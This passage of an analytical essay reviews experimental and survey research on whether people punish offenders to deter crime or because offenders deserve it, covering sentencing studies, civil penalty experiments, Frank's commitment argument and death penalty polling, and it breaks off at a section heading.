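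Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein tested whether extra facts about offenders would change how people ranked crimes. They showed 530 people online twelve of Robinson and Kurzban's crimes in pairs, and asked which offender in each pair should get more punishment. About half the participants read an extra fact about one offender in each pair. Only 25% of those without the extra facts wanted to punish a man who stole a drill more than a man who stole a microwave, compared with 81% of those who read that the drill thief had already served time for a similar theft. A vow to repeat an assault also reversed the majority's ranking. The extra facts made much less difference in the two pairs that involved killings.

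A previous conviction is a poor test of why people punish, though, because they may think that a thief who ignored one punishment deserves a heavier one. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein reply that Robinson himself does not count an offender's past deeds and remorse as part of desert. But the experiment is about what its participants wanted, and they may not have shared Robinson's classification.

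Treatment is a better test, because a programme that an offender completes after his crime does not change what he did. The same 530 people sentenced four repeat offenders, and about half of the participants read that each offender would enter a programme known to reduce reoffending. These participants gave sentences 26% to 43% shorter than the others did, and wanted 32% to 51% less time in prison. Some may have counted compulsory treatment as part of the punishment, but the simplest explanation is that they cared about preventing crime. They also wanted prison terms longer than the treatment required. The extra time could reflect desert, or a wish to deter other people, which treating one offender does not do.

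In a smaller study, 68 people sentenced offenders twice, before and after learning how treatment had turned out. When a violent juvenile's treatment succeeded, 85% changed his sentence, and the average cut was 71%. When a thief's treatment failed, 27% lengthened his sentence and 42% let experts decide how long to hold him. When a murderer had found religion and compensated his victim's family, 61% left his sentence unchanged.

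These results strongly suggest that people sometimes consider the future when they sentence. They do not contradict the findings on detection and publicity, because Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein studied what they call individual prevention (stopping a particular offender from offending again) and deliberately left out general deterrence.

### Other reasons to ignore the deterrence facts

Students might have ignored detection and publicity without wanting retribution for its own sake. Deterrence also calls for harsher punishment of worse crimes, so it could explain why they punished Ralph more than James. Carlsmith and colleagues can answer this well with John's story, because his offence was the same in both versions. Average severity was 3.7 when John stole for the workers and 4.5 when he stole for the loan sharks. That 0.8-point difference is a better measure of desert than the 1.4-point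 difference between James and Ralph, although it may not measure desert alone. Some students could have thought that stealing for the poor does less harm on balance, or that too few people do it to be worth deterring.

Lay people may also have their own theory of what deters. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people think different types of punishment send different messages to the person punished, and that some of these messages change behaviour better than others. When participants predicted how someone would behave after a punishment, they went by what that person believed the punishment to be, even if the belief was false. On such a theory, punishment works by teaching a lesson, so the probability of detection has no obvious role. A parent who thinks this way would match the punishment to how wrong the act was, to teach the child how wrong it was and so improve the child's behaviour.

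A reviewer of the deterrence studies suggested that prison terms may be a poor way to express deterrent aims, because people may think that catching more criminals prevents crime best. In James's story, for example, the store's bookkeeping makes theft impossible to detect, so the obvious remedy is better bookkeeping rather than an extra year in prison for one clerk. Prison terms cannot be a wholly unsuitable measure, since students in Study 2 gave longer sentences when the researchers asked them to think like deterrence theorists. Still, the researchers ran a third study partly to meet this objection.

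Comparing separate groups may also hide some concern for deterrence. A student who reads only about a crime that is almost impossible to detect has no easily detected crime to compare it with, and may not know how much weight to give the low chance of detection. John's reasons also varied between groups and did affect sentences, but a good or bad reason is easier to judge by itself than a probability.

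Carlsmith and colleagues mention another experiment that partly avoids this problem. They had 138 students sentence the toxic dumper, then told them what had changed in the ten years since the law was written and asked whether they would now increase the punishment. When the students learned that the harm was greater than it used to be, 21% more of them raised the sentence than when the harm had stayed the same. When they learned that the crime was becoming more common, only 5% more raised it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected both facts to matter. Evidently, people asked directly whether to revise a sentence don't automatically respond to whatever they have just read, which makes the large effects of treatment in Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's smaller study more credible.

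The students may have thought it unfair to punish one man more because other people had taken up his crime. Carlsmith and colleagues similarly suggest, though they had not tested it, that people may think about deterrence when they consider penalties for a whole type of crime but about desert when they sentence an individual. If they are right, stories about individuals can't show everything people want from the criminal law. But a sense of fairness that only forbids excessive punishment would not explain why the students didn't give shorter sentences when the crime was easy to detect. Someone who wanted to deter without exceeding what the offender deserved could still have done so.

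All the participants in the deterrence studies were Princeton students. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that educated people should be more likely than others to follow the principles of deterrence, and that earlier research found only weak links between demographic groups and views on just punishment. Their first point is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show whether the findings hold in other cultures, which they agree should be tested.

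Darley writes that people read these stories and choose a sentence very quickly, which he takes as a clue that they are using intuition. Many psychologists distinguish intuition, which is fast and automatic and which people can't observe at work, from slower, deliberate reasoning, which can correct an intuition but often doesn't. If Darley is right, the students noticed that a crime was hard to detect and never asked themselves whether this should matter. That would also explain their indifference, but people can apply a learned rule of thumb just as quickly as they can feel that someone deserves to suffer. The students had little reason to question such a rule when reading about James, Ralph and John, because punishing any of them might well have deterred somebody.

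## The gap between stated reasons and sentences given

Many people say that punishment exists to prevent crime, and supporters of the death penalty have often given deterrence as their reason. We might expect a different answer if people choose sentences based on what offenders deserve. In their third study, Carlsmith and colleagues compared what people said they wanted with the sentences they chose.

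### Wanting prevention, sentencing for desert

The researchers told 351 Princeton students about a company that knew someone had embezzled money but didn't know who. As in John's story, the money was going either to underpaid workers or to gambling, and the crime was either easy or difficult to detect. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how much of its resources the company should spend on catching the thief and how much on preventing similar thefts. They then learned that the thief was in custody and chose a sentence on a longer scale.

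| Average answer | For workers, easy to detect | For workers, hard to detect | For gambling, easy to detect | For gambling, hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the thief | 4.09 | 3.40 | 4.93 | 4.52 |
| Prevent future thefts | 5.43 | 5.24 | 5.73 | 5.66 |
| Sentence | 5.42 | 5.17 | 6.70 | 6.78 |

Overall, the students gave 5.5 to prevention and 4.2 to catching the thief, where 4 meant a normal effort. Both figures were higher when the thief was a gambler, by about 0.4 points for prevention and one point for catching him. When the theft was hard to detect, the figure for catching the thief was about half a point lower, and the figure for prevention was no higher. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that students were trading one kind of spending against the other, but that should have raised spending on prevention. More likely, the students thought that chasing a thief who is hard to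 catch wastes money.

The researchers concluded that the students' wish to prevent crime varied with facts that are irrelevant under any coherent theory of utility. This is too strong, because someone who thinks that stealing for the poor does some good has less reason to prevent it. The two spending questions also measure the two motives poorly. A company can prevent theft with better audits, without punishing anyone, and catching thieves is also a way to deter them. Retributivists want fewer thefts too, so the high figure for prevention does not show that students preferred deterrence to desert.

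When the researchers described the two philosophies and asked the students how strongly they supported each, the students rated their support at 5.4 out of 7 for desert and 4.7 for deterrence. They endorsed both philosophies, desert slightly more, and then sentenced almost entirely by desert. The paper's abstract refers to "strongly stated preferences for deterrence theory", which makes the students seem to have contradicted themselves more than they did. As in Study 1, students who said they favoured deterrence responded somewhat more to the difficulty of detection, though the evidence was again weak.

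### Sentencing on instruction

In Study 2, the researchers asked 96 of the students to sentence the same offender three times. The students first gave whatever punishment they thought appropriate. They then read short accounts of desert and deterrence and sentenced again from each point of view, in varying order. The average severity was 3.8 at first, 3.7 for desert and 4.8 for deterrence.

The students repeated their first answer when told to give the offender what he deserved, but not when told to deter. The wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because the account of deterrence called for a punishment "too high for a person to risk committing the crime", which sounds like a request for a harsher sentence. Still, the result suggests that the students' first answers were not their best attempt at deterrence.

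The account of deterrence also stated that punishment should increase if the offender is unlikely to be caught. The students ignored this and raised their sentences whether the crime was easy or hard to detect. Carlsmith and colleagues infer that the students took deterrence to mean just more punishment. The researchers add that people who vote for laws meant to deter crime may largely be expressing a desire to see criminals punished.

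However, this finding weakens the main argument of the earlier experiments, which assumed that people who want to deter will punish hard-to-detect crimes more. These students were trying to deter and had just read the rule, but they still did not follow it. Failing to punish such crimes more is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't want to deter. The one-point rise in severity is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the students understood the formula.

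### Approving a law and rejecting its results

Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, reported two studies of nationally representative samples. In the first, 133 people assigned punishments in line with retribution, but their stated reasons did not correlate with how retributive their punishments were. The two could still be related. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.17 about half the time, and if nearly everyone punishes according to what offenders deserve, people differ too little in how they punish for their stated reasons to predict much.

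In the second study, 125 people judged laws designed to deter. They tended to call such laws fair in the abstract but often rejected them when shown how they were applied. One example was a pair of school drug policies. Under Policy A, the school expels any pupil who breaks the rules, whatever the drug or quantity, to "send a clear message". Under Policy B, the punishment depends on how serious the offence is. Distributing drugs leads to expulsion, while having a marijuana pipe might lead only to suspension, and the school considers whether the drug was medicinal and whether the pupil has offended before.

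Policy A sounds firm and even-handed, but it would require a school to expel a girl who gives a classmate a pill for period pain, along with the drug dealers. Carlsmith concluded that people support laws they later find unjust because they don't know their own motives. People who approve of Policy A may instead not have thought of cases like the girl's. Changing one's mind about a rule after seeing an unexpected result is ordinary learning, and people do it with tax laws and parking regulations too.

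People who want only to deter could also reject Policy A on Bentham's grounds, because a pupil who already risks expulsion for carrying a pipe has nothing more to lose by selling drugs. Carlsmith argues in a footnote that believers in deterrence need not worry about punishing minor crimes too harshly, because the threat will prevent the crimes and nobody will have to carry it out. He cites Draco, the Athenian lawgiver who made death the penalty for nearly every crime. The argument works only if the threat never fails, but it has failed whenever a school has to expel a pupil.

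### Not knowing one's own motives

Carlsmith's explanation draws on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of evidence that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments. In one study it describes, 52 passersby chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

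Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their own reasons by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking. A person who is asked why she wants a thief jailed might give the reason she has heard most often, that jail prevents theft, whether or not it influenced her.

According to the same theory, however, people accurately report what influenced them when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. The offender's wickedness is both, so students should have been able to say that John's gambling debts made them harsher. They could still be wrong about their aim. A student may know that the gambling affected her sentence but mistakenly believe that she added the extra months to deter other gamblers.

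Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. More recent evidence suggests that people can know more about how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they gave each attribute. The researchers calculated the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, the reported and calculated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

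Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for judging the weights correctly, did worse than the choosers, who evidently weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. But Morris and colleagues had told the choosers in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and choosing a flat arouses less anger than sentencing a criminal. The study also tested whether people know which facts they weigh, not whether they know what they are trying to achieve.

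### Different reasons for laws and for cases

People may also understand their motives but want different things from the law in general and from a particular sentence. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher Rawls (1955) distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. In his example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects good people from bad people. A judge gives the first kind of reason, based on what J did, while a legislator gives the second, based on the effects of having prisons.

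Rawls thought even a utilitarian should want judges to base punishment on past crimes. To show why, he imagined "telishment", an institution in which officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they think punishing him will do good. Nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would have reason to fear being framed next. A system that lets officials decide each case by its consequences could therefore have worse consequences than one that punishes only the guilty.

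If people think like this, their support for deterrence does not conflict with the sentences they give. They might value desert in individual cases only because it makes the system work better. Carlsmith and colleagues make a similar suggestion about types of crime and individual offenders, but they leave open whether people have any such justification in mind.

Rawls's distinction does not fit the experiments very well, though. His judge imposes the penalty that the law assigns, and his legislator chooses that penalty. The students had no law to apply and chose the amount of punishment themselves, so on Rawls's account they should have considered deterrence. People who accept a rule for its general effects should also usually accept its results in particular cases, but with the school policies, participants often did not. They may have wanted laws to deter only within the limits of what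 offenders deserve, which gives desert a larger role than Rawls's legislator would.

### Giving the respectable reason

People may also know they want retribution but prefer not to admit it. The paper *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity* takes as its working hypothesis that this happens in certain kinds of situation, and calls the motive "covert retributivism". Defenders of torture usually say that it produces information, but Carlsmith (2008), in *Torture's attraction is not information -- it's retribution*, reported experimental evidence that people who endorse torture have a stronger desire for retribution than belief in its usefulness. That result alone does not show whether they are hiding the desire or are unaware of it.

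In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith asked people about "deservingness" instead of "retribution", because the negative associations of "retribution" might embarrass them. The students in Study 3 also read about deservingness and endorsed it more strongly than deterrence, which they would be unlikely to do if they were ashamed of wanting offenders to get what they deserve.

People also volunteer retributive reasons. In *Punishment after Life*, a study of prison sentences longer than a human life, participants wrote down why they had chosen their sentences. On average, they gave 1.08 retributive reasons, such as that the offender deserved it, and 0.25 reasons about consequences. In *Justification of Sentencing Decisions*, a Japanese study of child neglect cases, participants divided the weight of their decision among several aims. In serious cases, they gave retribution somewhat more weight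 than general deterrence, which came second. Shame may explain some answers, but people don't always hide a wish for retribution, and some report mixed motives.

Economic games leave the question open. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) found that players' reports of deterrent motives matched their behaviour, but their reports of retributive motives did not. This mismatch could reflect either poor insight into their own motives or embarrassment.

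### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could adapt Morris and colleagues' method to sentencing. Each participant would sentence many offenders whose crimes differed in harm, motive and difficulty of detection, then report how much each fact had mattered and what the sentences were for. To test whether embarrassment affects these reports, the researchers could convince half the participants that a machine would detect lies. If these participants admitted to retribution more often, the others had probably been hiding it.

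Training could help test whether people lack insight into how they decide. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on why people overlook their own mental processes, proposes checking whether people report their decisions more accurately after learning to attend to them. If they do, the untrained participants were failing to notice how they decided. Training would be less likely to change the answers of people who already knew how they decided but preferred not to say.

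Researchers could test whether people have one aim for laws and another for cases by asking the same participants to set the penalty for a type of crime and to sentence one person who committed it. Participants who think like Rawls's legislator should set higher penalties for crimes that are hard to detect, even if they ignore detection when sentencing the individual. Participants who ignore detection in both tasks may still want to deter crime but not know how, as the students in Study 2 seem not to have known. The researchers could then tell participants that judges who sentence by desert make the law worse at preventing crime. Participants who valued desert only because it serves the system should then give it up, while those who value it for its own sake should still want judges to follow it.

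## Neglect of consequences in civil penalties and the moral heuristics account

People who ignore how hard a crime is to detect may want to deter crime without knowing how. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by telling people exactly what effect a punishment will have. They have mostly done so with civil penalties, the sums a company must pay when its products or waste harm someone, because they can easily specify in a story how the company will respond.

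### Penalties that do harm or do nothing

In a 1993 study by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov, respondents, including a group of judges, read about people harmed by a vaccine or a birth-control pill. The manufacturer had not clearly been negligent. The respondents decided separately how much the victim should receive and how much the company should pay as a penalty.

*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994), a review of this and similar research, describes a study in which respondents chose a penalty for a company in two cases. In one, a higher penalty would make this company and others like it try harder to make safe products. In the other, a higher penalty would make the company more likely to drop the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Anyone who wants to protect future patients should choose a lower penalty in the second case, but most respondents,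 judges included, chose the same penalty in both.

In another case, respondents read that the amount of the penalty would not change anyone's future behaviour, because the penalty would be secret and the company was insured against it and about to go out of business. Most of them still set the same penalty as for a company that would respond by making safer products.

A deterrent motive explains these answers less well than it explains indifference to the chance of detection. Respondents did not need a formula to see that driving a safe vaccine off the market does not make patients safer, and they saw the contrasting cases side by side. Someone who punishes only to deter should also have cut the secret penalty to zero, but most respondents left it unchanged.

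Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther found much the same in a 1993 study of hazardous waste, whose participants included judges and legislators. Participants considered two cases, one in which the penalty for dumping waste would make a company try harder to avoid producing it and one in which the penalty would make the company stop making a beneficial product. Most set the same penalty in both cases. Participants also preferred that companies clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, rather than spend the same money cleaning up far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed.

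Some respondents may not have believed what they read, since secrets leak and insurers raise their premiums. Others may have thought that the supply of vaccines was not a court's responsibility, because a court decides what one company owes and a legislature can protect vaccine makers in other ways, such as by paying their damages. Such a judge may care a great deal about consequences but leave them to somebody else. This explanation fits the legislators less well, though they too were setting a penalty rather than writing a law.

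Some respondents may have wanted the company to make amends rather than to suffer. In the secret case, respondents tended to set both the penalty and the compensation higher when the company paid the victim directly than when the penalty went to the government, which then compensated the victim. If they had only wanted the company to lose what it deserved, it should not have mattered who received the money.

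### Jurors and the chance that a company pays

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) returned to the probability of detection in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, using a sample closer to a real jury. They paid 699 jury-eligible adults in Phoenix, Arizona, to award punitive damages, which a jury may add to a victim's compensation to punish and deter. Each participant read three cases. In one, a five-year-old permanently damaged her lungs by swallowing allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof. In another, a hurried surgeon botched an operation on a broken leg. In the third, a car's faulty steering caused a crash that disfigured the driver.

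Each victim had already received $200,000 in compensation, and each company made about $150 million a year. The jurors also read how often a company in this position ends up paying its victims, which the researchers set at 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. The researchers explained that victims who go unpaid never learn what harmed them, don't know they can sue, or lose because they have bad lawyers.

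For a harm of $200,000, the standard formula sets the total payment at $200,000 divided by the probability of paying. The right-hand column below shows the punitive damages, which are this total minus the compensation. The jurors' averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large awards.

| Chance that the company pays | Jurors' average award | Award by the formula |
|---|---|---|
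| 1 in 100 | $893,769 | $19,800,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $973,268 | $1,800,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,069 | $800,000 |

By the formula, the first award should be about 25 times the last. The jurors' awards differed slightly in the opposite direction, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Awards vary widely between jurors, which can hide a small effect. But the jurors did award significantly different sums in the three cases, about 50% more for the steering than for the pills, so an effect of detection that large would probably have shown up too.

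The researchers acknowledged that the jurors might care about deterrence without understanding how the probability of having to pay affects it. They therefore asked two questions of 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, where first-year courses teach the theory of deterrence. In the first, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has fewer agents in Utah than in California and cannot send more, so an official proposes higher penalties in Utah to make up for the shortage. In the second, a construction worker is injured by his employer's "grotesquely reckless" safety practices. A jury awards him $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, but the judge strikes out the $300,000 because such a victim was certain to sue and be compensated.

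Of the students, 75% rejected the official's policy and 84.5% rejected the judge's. They almost certainly knew the theory, but neither result shows that they were indifferent to deterrence. Many may have thought it unfair to treat taxpayers in two states differently for the same offence. The researchers raise this objection, and also note that people may simply dislike the IRS.

The judge's ruling would also disappoint anyone who wants employers to stop being reckless, because the formula lets an employer carry on if recklessness is profitable even after he compensates everyone he injures. That is optimal deterrence in the economist's sense, but a student could reject it and still want a penalty high enough to deter every reckless employer. Looking back on this research in *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) writes that people care about deterrence but do not think in terms of optimal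 deterrence. The studies support the claim that people do not think in terms of optimal deterrence much better than they support the claim that people punish for its own sake.

### When people do take detection into account

Later research has found more concern for the probability of detection, at least under some conditions. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment*, report nine experiments, eight of them online and one with Israeli judges. They found almost no sign that anyone considered the probability when cases with different probabilities of detection were separated, but a substantial minority did when the cases were next to each other. In one experiment, asking about deterrent effects made this minority larger. Some participants thought it unfair to consider the probability, but more thought it relevant because of the need to deter.

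Baron and Ritov conclude that the neglect comes partly from the isolation effect, the tendency to concentrate on a decision's immediate effect and think little about secondary ones. On this view, many people who ignore detection have no principled objection to considering it, but it does not occur to them. Seeing the cases side by side may also suggest to participants that the researchers expect the difference to matter, so some of the minority may have been trying to give the answer they thought was expected.

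Kłusek (2023), in *People Want Optimal Deterrence: Just a Little Bit*, asked university students whether they would accept various uses of optimal deterrence theory by judges and officials. In one case, a judge who would normally fine a fraudster $10,000 orders a fine of $1,000, in line with the theory's formula, because this kind of fraud has become ten times as likely to be detected. The students rejected every use they were shown except an increase in severity as a matter of general policy. They were also more willing to accept small changes than large ones, and increases than decreases.

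The formula is as good a reason for lowering penalties as for raising them, so people who accepted it should not have preferred one to the other. The preference looks more like that of Carlsmith's Princeton students, who simply punished more when asked to deter. The students' greater tolerance for a general policy fits the suggestion that people apply deterrence to laws and desert to individuals. But when Baron and Ritov asked people to consider policies rather than individuals, the effects were inconsistent.

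The type of harm may matter as well. *When does the chance of getting caught matter?* (Kim, 2026) reports five experiments in which people consistently recommended harsher punishment for property crimes when the offender was less likely to be caught, though the increase was smaller than economic models prescribe. The chance of capture made no difference for bodily harm. All three Phoenix cases involved bodily harm, so jurors might have responded more to the chance of detection if the victims had lost only money. That would not explain the Princeton results, where students ignored the chance of detection even though the thieves took only money.

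Kim may have found this difference because people see theft as a calculated risk that a harsher penalty would discourage, but think violent offenders deserve punishment however likely they were to be caught. If so, the same person can punish theft mainly to deter it and violence mainly because the offender deserves it, and experiments on only one of these crimes would give a misleading picture of that person's motives.

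### A rule learned without its reason

Baron explains the neglect of consequences as overgeneralization, or applying a rule beyond the cases in which it serves its purpose. He compares it to a mistake that the psychologist Max Wertheimer noticed in geometry lessons. Pupils learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height. Some then apply the rule to similar-looking figures, where it gives the wrong answer, and fail to apply it to a long parallelogram turned on its side. They don't understand that the rule works because a triangle cut from one end of the parallelogram fits on the other end to make a rectangle. A pupil who remembers this can see that the same cut will not turn a trapezoid into a rectangle.

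A rule about punishment could develop in a similar way. Parents make up rules on the spot to deal with particular incidents. They tell a boy who has twisted his brother's arm that he must not hurt people, and perhaps that those who do must be punished. The rule about punishment is simple and usually has good effects. A child can probably understand it more easily than he can understand incentives, so he may learn the rule without the reason for it.

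A boy who learns to punish by the rule of retribution has few chances to correct it as he grows up. People who punish to deter will agree with him about nearly every thief and bully they meet, so they rarely have occasion to explain their reasons to him. Other people praise him for following the rule, and he becomes attached to it. When he later sits on a jury and hears about a child harmed by a vaccine, he penalises the manufacturer without asking whether the penalty will do any good.

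Baron's historical example is the rule of an eye for an eye, which began as a reform because it limited revenge at a time when feuds tended to escalate. A court that applies the rule by intuition to a company that has not been negligent may do harm.

The account gains some support from judgments in which nobody is punished. Baron describes experiments in which people decided how much compensation a third party should pay to someone who had been injured. They awarded more to a person blinded because a restaurant broke sanitary rules than to a person blinded by a mosquito bite, even when the victim did not know the cause and the restaurant would never learn of the award. A wish to see wrongdoers suffer cannot explain the extra money, because the restaurant loses nothing. But people used to seeing wrongdoers pay their victims might connect wrongdoing with larger awards even when someone else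 is paying. Alternatively, people may think a victim of wrongdoing is owed more than a victim of bad luck, whoever pays.

Baron also reports a case in which an argument weakened a moral rule. Many people would refuse a vaccine for a child if its risk of causing death was about half that of the disease it prevented, apparently because they thought causing a death was worse than letting one happen. This reluctance largely disappeared when researchers asked them to consider which decision they would want others to make for them, as we would expect if the rule were a heuristic. However, that rule concerns harming and failing to help, and the rule of retribution might be harder to weaken. Besides overgeneralized deterrence, Baron mentions anger and a sense of balance or equity as possible sources of retribution, and neither of these has to begin as a means of preventing anything.

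Sunstein has a related theory of moral heuristics, which are mental shortcuts for moral questions. Deciding which penalty would be best requires a juror to predict the behaviour of companies, insurers and future victims. It is much easier to punish in proportion to one's own outrage, a shortcut Sunstein calls the outrage heuristic. In his studies with Kahneman and Schkade, people who rated personal injury cases on bounded scales agreed closely about how outrageous each one was, and their outrage strongly predicted how severely they wanted to punish. Rich and poor, old and young, and black and white Americans gave similar ratings.

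Those findings show that outrage and punishment are correlated, but not that outrage is a shortcut. Outrage may have been a rough guide to how much punishment would prevent injuries, or a fairly direct measure of what the wrongdoers deserved. Sunstein calls people who use the outrage heuristic intuitive retributivists, which would be true either way.

More thought does not automatically lead people away from outrage either. In a study of about 3,000 people, jurors gave their own judgments and then deliberated in groups of six. Deliberation made groups that favoured severe punishment more severe and groups that favoured leniency more lenient. In the case of a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median award rose from $450,000 for individuals to $1 million for juries. This is only weak evidence against the heuristic account, because nobody had told the jurors that punishing the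 yacht builder would be useless, and they may have spent their time agreeing about how badly he had behaved.

### Whether the neglect is an error

We can call a judgment a misfired heuristic only if we know what the heuristic was meant to approximate. Someone who sincerely believes that penalties should match wrongdoing and that their effects are irrelevant applies her principle correctly when she chooses the same penalty in both vaccine cases. She could argue that deterrence is the heuristic. Asking what prevents crime usually leads to punishing the guilty in rough proportion to their guilt, but in her view it goes wrong when it recommends letting a guilty company off.

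In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, a reply to commentators on his theory, Sunstein (2005) maintains that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. His case about punishment relies on the premise that a law's consequences count for something. Most people would accept that premise, but it is too weak. A retributivist can agree that consequences matter and still hold that they may only settle questions that desert leaves open, such as whether an offender should pay a fine or do community service of equal severity. To show that she is wrong, Sunstein needs the stronger premise that consequences can sometimes outweigh desert, which she denies.

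Baron states the assumption openly and argues for it. He says that each of us has reason to want other people to follow the norms that best help everyone achieve their goals, and that in choosing these norms we should set aside the moral convictions we are trying to evaluate. For example, a patient has no reason to want jurors to follow a rule that deprives her of a safe vaccine.

This is persuasive about the vaccine, but much less so about the secret penalty. Baron grants that a norm is acceptable by his standard if it serves a goal that doesn't come from people's moral convictions. If people simply want wrongdoers to suffer, a secret penalty serves that goal even though it deters nobody. Baron also allows that satisfying people who want to see punishment might count among its benefits. So the respondents who left the secret penalty unchanged may not have made a mistake if they wanted punishment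 for its own sake, and we can't use the supposed mistake to show that they didn't want it.

### A threat that nobody can buy off

The economist Robert Frank argues that ignoring consequences can have good consequences. In his view, emotions can commit people to actions that would not otherwise be in their interest, and others who foresee this will treat them differently. Anger, for example, makes a threat credible.

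Suppose a builder can cheat a customer out of $1,000, and she will never deal with him again. Suing him would cost her $1,500 in fees and lost wages and get her nothing back, though he would have to pay a $3,000 fine to the state. Once he has cheated her, a customer who cares only about her own future losses will not sue, because that would raise her total loss from $1,000 to $2,500. A builder who knows this will cheat her. Even if she threatens to sue, he can offer her $100 to drop the matter, and she is better off accepting.

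Now suppose she will sue anyone who cheats her, whatever it costs. A builder who knows this expects to gain $1,000 and lose $3,000 if he cheats, so he does the work properly. She loses nothing and never goes to court. Her willingness to sue even at a loss protects her because nobody can bargain her out of it.

The disposition is useful only if builders can recognise it. Let *s* be the probability that a dishonest builder does so, and assume that he cheats her if he does not. She then loses $2,500 with probability 1 − *s*, compared with a certain loss of $1,000 if she never sues. Her vengefulness pays if

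2,500(1 − *s*) < 1,000, so that *s* > 0.6.

If dishonest builders recognise her temper three times in four, she loses $625 on average. If they recognise it only half the time, she loses $1,250 and would be better off forgiving them.

Frank's argument is sometimes used to defend retribution against the charge of irrationality, but it also bears on what punishers want. If the customer were following a rule of thumb about deterrence, the builder could cheat her and then point out, truthfully, that suing him would prevent nothing. She would see that the rule did not apply and drop the case. Her threat works only if her desire to punish survives this correction. So if evolution or upbringing made people vengeful because vengeful people are cheated less, we would expect them to come close to valuing retribution for its own sake, or at least to feel an anger that does not respond to argument. They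 would be motivated by desert or revenge, even though the function of their anger was to deter.

Baron doubts that evolution produced most of the rules he discusses, though he can imagine that retribution evolved from a tendency to counterattack. He adds that we need not endorse a norm just because it evolved, and that learning its origin may weaken our attachment to it, since we no longer have to assume that we hold it because it is right.

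Frank's argument also fits the experiments badly in one respect. A threat to fine dishonest builders is useful because they can avoid the fine by being honest. The vaccine makers had not clearly been negligent, and in one case a higher penalty would probably have led the company to stop making the vaccine. A public known to penalise such companies whatever the consequences would get fewer vaccines. At most, the argument explains why people might be disposed to punish in a way that has this result.

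### What the respondents who changed their penalties wanted

A respondent who values both giving the company what it deserves and having safe vaccines should lower the penalty at least a little when it would drive a safe vaccine off the market. If she doesn't, either she thinks the penalty should depend only on what the company deserves, or she hasn't considered the vaccine supply. The isolation effect makes the second explanation likely for many people. But the consequences she overlooks may be her real goal or only a side effect of achieving it. A woman who eats cake without thinking about her health may still want the cake for its own sake. So neglect of consequences alone cannot show whether people value punishment for its own sake or are following a heuristic or a habit.

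Baron points out that almost everyone sees an optical illusion, whereas many people in these experiments did not neglect consequences, so the neglect is not a fixed feature of human thought. Among the minority who changed their penalties, those who lowered them to save a useful product cared about their effects. In the earlier formula, *v*, the value they placed on prevention, was therefore above zero, but their answers don't determine *d*, the value they placed on desert.

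Respondents who lowered the secret penalty come closer to revealing *d*, because that penalty could not prevent anything. Those who cut it to zero showed no sign of wanting the company to suffer for its own sake, at least when it had not clearly been negligent. Any who only reduced it still wanted a punishment that they had read would change nobody's behaviour, and they had evidently taken that fact into account. Such respondents are better evidence for a terminal value than those who left the penalty unchanged, because they can't have been applying a rule about deterrence without checking whether deterrence would work.

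Baron and Ritov's later questions about deterrent effects led more people to consider the probability of detection, which suggests that some neglect is easy to correct. To find out whether correcting it would also remove the wish to punish, an experimenter would have to tell the respondents who left the secret penalty unchanged that it would achieve nothing, then ask whether the company should still pay it.

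## Support for the death penalty when deterrence is denied

Baron's respondents were not asked whether they would still want a punishment that prevented nothing, but pollsters have put much the same question to supporters of the death penalty for decades. The death penalty suits this question because its supporters have often defended it as a deterrent. *Social Psychological Processes Underlying Attitudes Toward Legal Punishment* (Vidmar and Miller, 1980) cites a 1973 Harris survey in which 76% of supporters, but only 29% of opponents, thought the death penalty more effective than a life sentence. If supporters want executions only because they expect fewer murders, their support should end when they no longer expect that result.

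Sentencing experiments suggest that people's stated reasons for punishing poorly predict the sentences they choose. A pollster can avoid this problem by asking people who say they support the death penalty because it deters crime whether they would still support it if it didn't.

However, the question tests only whether people want the extra severity of execution for its own sake. In practice the alternative is a long prison term, so someone who gives up the death penalty may still want the murderer to spend forty years in a cell because he deserves it. An opponent of the death penalty may also be a strict retributivist who thinks murder deserves life imprisonment.

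### What supporters say they would think

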